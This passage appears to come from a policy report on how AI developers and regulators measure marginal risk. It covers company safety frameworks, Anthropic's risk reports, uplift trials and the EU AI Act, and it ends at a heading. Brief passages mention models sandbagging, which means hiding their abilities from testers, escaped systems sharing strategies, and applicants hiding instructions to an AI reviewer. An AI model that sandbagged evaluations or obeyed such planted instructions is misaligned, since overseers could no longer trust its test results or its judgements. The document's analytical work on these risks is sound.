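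Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline takes little effort, and developers have little excuse for not doing it. Reducing aggregate risk is much harder, since no developer controls it.

A pre-AI baseline alone would not be enough either, since blocking the new model would save 2 lives a year, not the 28 estimated from that baseline. Publishing both figures would prevent both mistakes. A developer can estimate the pre-AI figure without testing anyone else's products, but for the post-AI figure it has to find out which available model helps attackers most, and by how much.

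One policy can use different baselines at different stages. Anthropic has a capability threshold for AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release therefore can't raise the baseline. The company considers rivals only later, when it decides what to do about a dangerous model.

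The baseline can also be a rate of change. Anthropic has another threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which it would treat as crossed if, among other things, progress doubled and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. In July 2026 it clarified how the threshold applies if AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose capabilities used to improve by ten points a year and still do, but would now improve by only four without AI tools. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would be without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic requires a doubling by both measures, so this case would not count. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, but it means AI could come to do much of a laboratory's research without crossing it.

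### Rivals in the companies' own rules

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly. The companies revise these voluntary policies often, so the wording below comes from the versions in force in October 2025.

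In some of the frameworks, the comparison helps determine whether a model counts as dangerous. The clearest case is Meta's framework of February 2025, whose thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". In the running example, attackers could cause 26 of the deaths with either the old models or the new one, so none of these models uniquely enables them. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, each could argue that the other's model would enable the same scenario, and neither model would be critical. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

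Microsoft and Amazon used milder versions. Microsoft considered the help a model gives beyond existing tools and information, including open-weight models already available. Amazon looked for "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, and gave internet search as its example. Amazon did not specify whether "existing tools" included other companies' models, which could change the result a great deal.

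OpenAI takes rivals' systems into account at a later stage, after it has judged a model dangerous. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no provision for this, but the second version, from April 2025, has a section headed "marginal risk". If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promises to announce the adjustment, to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and to share information that supports this claim.

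OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but the protection it provides depends on that developer's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still keep the promise. The promise to announce the change is more useful, because the public then learns that the company considers its model dangerous and has relaxed its rules anyway. Under Meta's approach, a company that finds its model is not uniquely dangerous has no exception to announce, because the model never reaches the threshold.

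Google DeepMind's position is less clear. In February 2025, the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework made the company's adoption of its protocols partly dependent on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, published in September, dropped that sentence but still allowed the company to adjust its recommended security levels, for example if a model lacked "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". It also described some protective measures as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

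On a narrow reading, version 3.0 permits the comparison only for security, meaning protection against theft of the model's weights. The reasoning is sound if the other model's weights are public, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a comparable one. It is less convincing if "publicly available" includes closed models that customers can use but not copy. On a broader reading, the remark about industry-wide adoption could also justify weaker safeguards against misuse. The narrow reading fits the text better, because the remark describes when measures are effective and does not permit dropping them. A company under commercial pressure might still prefer the broader reading.

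### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, made only a narrow exception for rivals' behaviour. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to defend against it. Even then, it would act only in consultation with government authorities.

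In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much wider exception. It could now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept the exception, although Anthropic described the policy on its first page as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Someone who read only that page would have expected a firm limit on the danger from Anthropic's models, whatever its rivals did.

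Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, and version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change in the starting point for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower standard and will raise it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model weights is now a recommendation for the industry rather than a company commitment. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, but dropped its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

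Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They argue that the collective problem is real and that the old policy created bad incentives. If the company had declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have had to take very costly measures or even pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. If it had kept both the promise to pause and the exception, it would also have been tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without also adopting the new reporting.

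That reporting makes up for part of the loss. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current in early December. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses absolute risk. If the company finds that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and defends its decision to go ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is relatively small, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how much the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

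Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the report. If the marginal argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve it too. This is a real check because it requires people who don't run the company day to day to endorse the argument. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is "high" and whether the role is "major", and the policy defines neither word.

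An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their efforts, and delay until it does. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the list omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safety measures. It predicts that the company will go ahead in that case as long as its own measures seem sufficiently better. Anthropic has said that it would strongly consider a pause in situations outside the list, and the reporting duty would still apply, though a duty to explain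 a release is much weaker than a commitment to delay it.

### The Risk Reports

The first Anthropic *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives both the marginal and the absolute risk for each threat. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk that the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The later wording of the policy instead defines absolute risk as what remains after the company's own safeguards.

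The February definition works well as a test of the company's own conduct, because the company can't use worse competitors as an excuse. In the running example, if every developer offered only the new model, there would be about 128 deaths a year, assuming that identical models cause no additional deaths. That is 28 more than without AI, whereas the competitor baseline showed an increase of only 2. With the rivals' own models still in use, the actual toll would be 132, because those models include some dangers that the new one lacks. A careful company that asks what would happen if everyone behaved as it does will therefore underestimate the danger when others are careless.

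In February, Anthropic rated the risk as "very low" for three of the four threats it assessed, adding "but not negligible" for two. It rated the risk from the fourth, new chemical and biological weapons, as "low", with substantial uncertainty. None of these ratings was high, so the company did not need to justify any of them by comparing itself with its rivals.

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The August 2026 *Risk Report* supports the estimate with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The claims concern the models, Anthropic's controls and its analysis of the threats, and none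 refers to a competitor. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document's coverage of absolute as well as marginal risk. Since the company still rated the main risks as low, the rule about board approval seems not to have been tested in a hard case yet.

Outsiders can check some of this. The nonprofit evaluator METR had access to a private version of the report and other confidential data when it reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a disagreement could determine whether the stricter rules apply, because Anthropic must justify a marginal argument only once it has concluded that the absolute risk is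 high. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review, though Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

### Would one company's restraint help?

The case for comparing oneself with competitors is that a single company's safeguards may accomplish very little. Suppose that safeguards on the new model would stop three-quarters of the attacks it could assist. If it were the only AI system, they would prevent 21 of the 28 deaths. But the attackers behind 26 of those deaths can turn to another model, so the same safeguards prevent only 1.5 of the remaining 2, while being just as burdensome. OpenAI makes this point when it writes that another developer's conduct could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

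Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning is intuitive, but suspect a motive not stated openly in any of the frameworks. Safeguards take time and money, so a company that has them may lose ground to one that doesn't. However, a reputation for safety can also attract customers and talented staff.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the pause would increase the total risk, not merely fail to reduce it. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In February 2026 the company believed that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

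People often confuse the argument that a developer adds little risk with the argument that its participation does some good. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, criticizes marginal risk as a standard because it "gives us baby steps towards catastrophe". A commenter replied that people build advanced AI because they think their participation improves the odds of a good future, and that they don't justify their work by how little danger they add. That may well describe their motives, but it is a claim about benefits and needs different evidence. A company that relies on it should show what its safety research has achieved and whether its presence speeds up the race. It can't show either by pointing out that competitors have similar models. Anthropic's reporting rule sensibly requires an account of the benefits as well as a comparison of risks.

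### What a company would have to verify

Even on the narrower argument, a company must establish three things before it lowers its safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, the frameworks do not explain how a company would establish them.

A company must first show that its rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Developers find this difficult even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without knowing for certain whether the model needed them. With a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. Companies have occasionally tested one another's models, which helps. But a competitor may also keep its most capable model for internal use, as Anthropic did in August with one it called Model 2, and outsiders can't test such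 a model.

Next, the company must show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and others are hard to detect from a model's answers. Two developers may also achieve equal protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards, let alone a rival's.

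Finally, the company must show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. To do that, it has to define "meaningfully" and estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk. It therefore has to estimate total risk, which companies hoped to avoid by turning to incremental risk.

These errors are unlikely to cancel out. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards will conclude that it may lower its own safeguards, and it has a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. The opposite mistakes leave the company's safeguards in place, which costs it money but does no other damage. An outside assessor could correct for this bias more easily than the company can.

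The first two steps are much easier if the rival model has open weights, because anyone can download it and test its abilities and safeguards. The competitor baseline is therefore most reliable for dangers that an open-weight model has already created. The EU's Code of Practice appears to accept that comparison for security measures. A company comparing its model with a closed rival can usually offer little more than an informed guess.

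### When attackers can choose

Suppose a company has verified all of this, and a rival's model is equally capable and less protected. Even then, the total risk from misuse stays the same only under certain conditions, of which Williams and colleagues name three.

First, attackers must know about the rival's dangerous model. They may not, since information about what a model can do is often private, and some will use the best-known product even if another would serve them better. Second, they must be able to switch to the rival's model easily. They usually can, but moving from a closed service to an open-weight model may require expensive hardware and technical skill. Third, the two models must not be more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

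Attackers' lack of awareness alone can change the increment considerably. The increment of 2 in the running example assumes that the attackers behind all 26 overlapping deaths would otherwise use an existing model. If half of those deaths would come from attackers who don't know that existing models could help them, a release without safeguards would add 13 more deaths, and the true increment would be 15. It could be even higher if the models complement each other.

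OpenAI and Anthropic promise to tell the public if they relax their safeguards because of a competitor. Such an announcement makes the companies accountable for the decision, but attackers can also learn from it that a dangerous and poorly protected model exists, and perhaps which one. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid informing attackers, provided there is a regulator with the expertise to understand it.

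The argument from competitors is even weaker for accidents, since a rival's faulty chatbot does not protect the customers of a company that drops its own safeguards. It is weaker again for loss of control. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and note that two models could double the probability. If the chances are independent, the combined probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%, so the second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. Escaped systems might also exchange code or strategies, which would make the chances dependent and could increase the danger.

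Competition can weaken standards even if every company estimates its increment correctly. With a competitor baseline, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone whose policy allows the comparison. If one developer drops its safeguards, several others may soon follow, each able to show that its own decision made little difference. Under a 2023 baseline, one developer dropping its safeguards would not change any other company's increment.

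Companies can also use the comparison to raise standards, as GAMAB does in transport. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protective measure, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it promises to make a significant effort to match or exceed that measure. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise. The promise is modest, because Anthropic will not necessarily delay a release to keep it, and a company eager to release a model will more easily notice a rival's weak safeguards than its strong ones.

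## Measuring how much risk a system adds

After choosing a baseline, a regulator still has to estimate how much risk a new system adds to it. A new model has no record of past harm, so analysts reason through how a particular misuse would happen, run experiments comparing people with and without the model, and combine the results into an estimate of expected harm. None of these methods directly measures the added risk, R(S with i) − R(S).

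### Six steps for judging a misuse

Kapoor and colleagues based their framework for marginal risk on threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The analyst goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
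4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of the paper's cases is fake sexual images of real people. Individuals and online groups make them, usually of acquaintances or public figures. The harm is older than generative AI. People used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram used earlier techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Some defences also existed. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removals.

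The evidence of added risk was strong. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no editing skill can then use it. They can also easily bypass its guardrails, and by early 2024 several incidents had harmed people. Defence was difficult because many of these models run on a phone or laptop, although the authorities could still act against models built for this purpose and against the images themselves. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that people would keep misusing the models already released, however safe later ones became, and concluded that open models added considerable risk.

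Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. By December 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* described cyberattacks as a field where AI was already increasing the risk. That description covers all AI, so it does not refute a judgement about open models, but it is a good reason to recheck the assumptions.

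Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing emails to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. A study might show, for example, that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but include no comparison with what a web search gives. The findings of the incomplete studies may still be correct, but on their own they could not show whether open models had increased the risk or by how much.

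The framework produces ratings such as "low" and "considerable", which a regulator cannot compare with a limit of five deaths a year. It also covers only misuses that someone has already thought of. Experiments can help most with the framework's fourth step, the evidence of added risk.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much an AI system improves people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with the AI system or a control group with other tools, such as web search. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for instance by being better with computers.

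Researchers usually report the difference with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the result is a ratio of success rates, 1 means no difference, so a trial whose interval includes 1 has not ruled out an effect of zero.

Three trials published in 2026 illustrate the method. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had novices solve hard biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In a trial by the developer Amazon, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and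 colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which specialists then scored.

| Trial | Participants | Control group | Models | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% with AI completed the core tasks, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Computer | 57 novices | Internet without AI | Leading models of mid-2025 | Accuracy 4.16 times that of the control group (2.63 to 6.87) |
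| Amazon | 527 non-experts | Web search | A frontier model before release | "Material" uplift in one of four weapon types; judged as pass or fail |

The laboratory result offers limited reassurance because its interval is very wide. It is consistent with AI having cut novices' chances by three-quarters or having multiplied them by two and a half. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

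Other measurements from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In the task of growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Taken together, the results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little in the laboratory and probably did not triple their chances of success.

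Models of the same generation helped novices far more with tasks at a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues did not fully randomise their study, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The tasks are a better explanation, because a model can often answer a written question outright, whereas someone in a laboratory must also handle equipment and notice when the model is wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A regulator who wants to know how often an attack would succeed should give more weight to the laboratory result, because a successful attack requires more than correct answers.

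Neither trial shows what a skilled user could do. In the computer trial, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. As people get better at using AI, the uplift from the same model could grow.

Amazon's trial tested two ways of using a model. Some participants had AI from the start, some never had it, and others wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions. Compared with web search, only radiological plans met this standard. But in all four areas, specialists rated at least 19% of the AI-assisted work as equal to or better than expert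 instruction, so a test of the model's output alone would have raised concern in every area.

Before release, Amazon added training and filters aimed at the problem, repeated the test, and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Few measurements of incremental risk have affected a product so directly. But the participants only wrote plans, so specialists had to guess how likely the plans were to succeed. A team led by the model's developer also chose a tenth of the scale as the threshold for "material", and a threshold set by a regulator would be more credible.

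### Which increment does a trial measure?

In the running example, the new model adds 28 deaths a year to a world without AI but 2 to a world with today's rival models. A trial whose control group has no AI provides evidence about the first figure. To learn about the second, researchers would have to give the control group the best models already available. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such studies, points out that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the people in the comparison have AI.

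Giving the control group existing AI models makes the trial much harder to run, because the difference between the groups will usually be smaller. Suppose that 10% of people succeed with existing models and 12% with the new one. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The laboratory trial had 77 people with AI and 76 without. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would require about 6,500 people per group. Nobody is likely to run a laboratory trial that large for each new model, so regulators will have little direct evidence about small increases in risk over rival models.

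### From probabilities to expected harm

Analysts also need the number of attempts and the damage from each success to estimate expected harm from a trial result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* includes both. In its approach, analysts choose a scenario with a particular attacker, target and method, and split it into steps. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. They do this first for attackers with little or no AI, and then for attackers with a model of a given ability.

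The table describes an invented scenario in which criminals extort money from small companies. Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Trick an employee into revealing a password | 10% | 15% |
| Reach valuable files unnoticed | 40% | 50% |
| Make the company pay | 25% | 25% |
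| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 1% | 1.875% |
| Successful attacks a year | 10 | 30 |
| Expected loss, at $200,000 each | $2 million | $6 million |

AI adds $4 million a year to losses. If it had improved the steps without attracting extra attempts, the loss would have been $3.75 million, and AI would have added only $1.75 million. More than half of the added harm therefore comes from the extra attempts, which an uplift trial doesn't measure because the researchers decide how many people take part.

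For the column with AI, the method relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts how often a given criminal group would succeed at this step if a particular task were the hardest that a model could do reliably. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and then revise them. A computer then draws values from the ranges many times and calculates the loss each time, which gives a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

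This takes experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario. To save time, the researchers also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which group was right.

The researchers also tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad estimates. They gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. They warned the expert that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three. For one step, the researchers had raised the estimate from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. For another, they had lowered it from 90% to 25%, and the expert replied that the step would not be a significant obstacle.

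*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concludes that the review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. The test is weak evidence for this, because it involved only one expert, who had been told to look for errors. The expert called another of the false values only "a little high", although it was 90% instead of 70%. A reviewer who catches large errors may still miss smaller ones, which compound when the probabilities are multiplied. In a chain of ten steps, overestimating each probability by a fifth makes the whole attack look about six times as likely to succeed.

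Even good estimates would cover only the chosen scenarios. In the researchers' cyberattack example, the possible attackers, targets and methods could form 560 combinations, from which they picked a small set, mostly with historical precedents. They acknowledge that decision-makers would ideally have a figure for total risk, and that they gave up breadth to get enough detail. An estimate of the incremental risk in one extortion scenario likewise leaves out the risk that releasing the model adds through every other kind of misuse and every way the model could fail.

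### Comparing a system with what it replaces

An organisation that wants to replace an existing process with AI can use that process as the baseline, but it may not know how well the process worked. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to judge whether the new system is riskier, and where the difference comes from, using measures that a computer can calculate without knowing the correct answers. These include whether each system gives the same answer when asked twice, how it performs on standard tests, and how the two systems fare against each other in simple games.

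Chen and colleagues tried part of the method on an organisation that has two people score each application, with a third to settle large disagreements. An AI reviewer would replace one person. It gave consistent scores but agreed with the human reviewers less than they agreed with each other, and it was slightly more sensitive to changes in wording. It saved time, but applicants might be able to hide instructions to the AI in their documents. Chen and colleagues report these findings without figures.

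This is a sensible way to find out where a new system behaves differently, but it doesn't show which system is safer. For example, a reviewer can be consistent while always undervaluing small companies. The method also assumes that the risk of the old process is tolerable and that the AI brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. A manager can check the second assumption for a tool that sorts applications, but for a frontier model, the regulator still needs to find out whether it is true.

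### Is the increment easier to measure than the total?

The case for regulating incremental risk relies on subtraction to remove uncertainty about the background risk. Trials partly achieve this. Both groups in the laboratory trial had the same equipment, tasks and time, so the researchers could compare them fairly despite having badly misjudged how hard the tasks were. But the misjudgement still made the result imprecise, because there were so few successes that the interval was too wide for the researchers to conclude much.

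In some fields, total risk is easier to estimate than the risk a system adds. Suppose police and insurance records show that extortion cost exactly $2 million a year before AI, as in the example, but experts disagree about the effect of AI. They estimate between 1,000 and 2,500 attempts a year with AI, with a success rate of 10% to 20% at the first step and 40% to 60% at the second. The total annual loss is then between $2 million and $15 million, and the loss added by AI is between zero and $13 million, so the experts can be sure that extortion is a problem but not that AI has made it worse.

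A year later, new records would show the actual total, but nobody could observe the same year without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that models and attack statistics change at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI capability.

Estimates of the increment also go out of date quickly. One of the laboratory trial's organisers counted four new frontier models launched while it was running (METR, 2026). Participants received two newer models partway through, which changed the treatment, although *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the version. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) adds that a change to the user interface alone could raise or lower uplift. In June 2026, about a year after the laboratory trial began, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 without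 safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That judgement concerns attackers more capable than novices, so it doesn't contradict the trial, but the trial's result is not a suitable estimate for 2026 models.

A control group without AI also resembles fewer and fewer real people, and if many of its members use AI secretly, a trial will underestimate the model's effect. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and network, including the summaries that search engines now display, but four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use of AI. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

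Small trials provide little evidence about rare disasters. If none of 77 people succeeds at a dangerous task, the true success rate could still be almost 4%, so if 1,000 people tried, nearly 40 might succeed. It may also be a mistake to focus on the average participant, since one unusually able attacker could cause a catastrophe. Risk models can include such a person, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* states that its approach probably underestimates risks dominated by a few extreme events, and recommends modelling those separately.

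The risk of losing control of a system is even harder to measure, because there is no historical baseline and no human attacker whom researchers could assign to a control group. Researchers can compare how often a new model and its predecessor misbehave in tests, but they can't tell from a higher rate how much more likely a disaster has become. A model might also hide its abilities from testers, which researchers call sandbagging. Every estimate that relied on its test scores would then be too low, and adding more scenarios would not correct the error.

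Added risk is easier to measure than total risk when the task is well defined, failures are common, and researchers can observe people with and without the system. A medical chatbot meets these conditions much better than a model that might help someone cause a pandemic. For the more dangerous models, the most practical proposal comes from the organiser of the laboratory trial, which is to run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the cheaper tests that companies run before each release. METR reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, within the range for leading biology benchmarks, and that finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money.

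The organiser limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, which excludes open weights. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights would have to rely on the cheaper tests alone. In 2025, those tests led most experts to overestimate how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, and nobody knows whether forecasts based on them will be wrong in the same direction for the next generation of models.

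## Sorting systems into risk tiers

Most AI laws sort systems or developers into tiers, with heavier duties for those that seem more dangerous, and do not require anyone to measure the risk that a system adds. A developer's duties rise only when it or its system enters a higher tier. This suits lawmakers who don't know what a technology will be able to do, because they can write the duties for a dangerous class before any system belongs to it, provided they can name a feature that officials can use to identify such systems or their developers.

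AI laws and proposals mostly use four such features: what a system is for, what it can do, how much computing power its training took, and how big its developer is. None of these measures incremental risk unless the law also states a baseline. In the running example, a new model would add 28 deaths a year if it were the only AI system, but adds 2 when its rivals are already available. If a law puts every model above a certain amount of training computation in the top tier, the new model's rivals have no effect on its tier. To make the tier incremental, the legislature would have to define it as something like "a model that adds more than five expected deaths a year to a world with the models on sale last January".

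Definitions that compare a model with its rivals look incremental, though in practice they work almost in the opposite way to a limit on incremental risk. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and calls this a moving benchmark. Under this definition, a model that only equals its rivals still counts as frontier, even though it may add very little misuse risk. A dangerous model stops counting as frontier once better ones appear, although attackers can do as much with it as before.

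### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts most systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring. Its "high-risk" class covers safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, as well as listed uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the systems meet the requirements before selling them. The Act sets lighter transparency duties for chatbots and image generators, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and no specific duties for most other systems.

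The first bans took effect in February 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also bans AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. According to the European Commission, that ban began to apply in December 2026.

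Sorting by use doesn't work well for a general-purpose model, because customers can use the same model to write poems or to screen job applicants. The Act therefore has separate rules for such models, which have applied since August 2025. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open ones. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the most capable models, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

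The Act presumes that a model belongs to this upper class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. Developers can therefore predict fairly well how the Commission will treat their models, and the Commission can still step in when the threshold leaves a model misclassified.

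### Fixed categories and new uses

Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University London, argues in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK’s incrementalism* (2024) that the Act's categories adapt badly. Gikay calls the method "compartmentalized" and thinks it regulates some uses too much and others too little. A regulator should consider how severe a harm could be, which class it belongs in, and how often it actually happens, because technical or organisational measures can make a severe harm rare. A list of uses covers the first two but barely accounts for the third. Gikay attributes the design largely to the EU's wish to stay consistent with its older product safety laws.

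For example, the Act lists AI that prices life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI that prices car insurance. A faulty system could overcharge drivers by just as much, yet its provider would have none of the high-risk duties. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of a use already there. Car insurance could probably meet the first condition, because the Act lists insurance under essential services. A dangerous use outside all eight areas would need new legislation. The Act also exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as AI that performs only a narrow procedural task. Gikay's charge is therefore too strong for small gaps but fair for uses that nobody foresaw, which matter most when future capabilities are uncertain.

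Gikay prefers the British approach, in which each sector's existing regulator applies five common principles. "Incrementalism" in the paper's title means building up rules gradually, not regulating incremental risk. But a sector regulator is well placed to compare a hiring tool with the human recruiters it replaces, a comparison the EU's list does not require. However, developers know less about their duties in advance under the British approach. It also leaves a gap for frontier models, because the regulators of medicine, banking and employment each see only part of what one model can do.

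### California and New York

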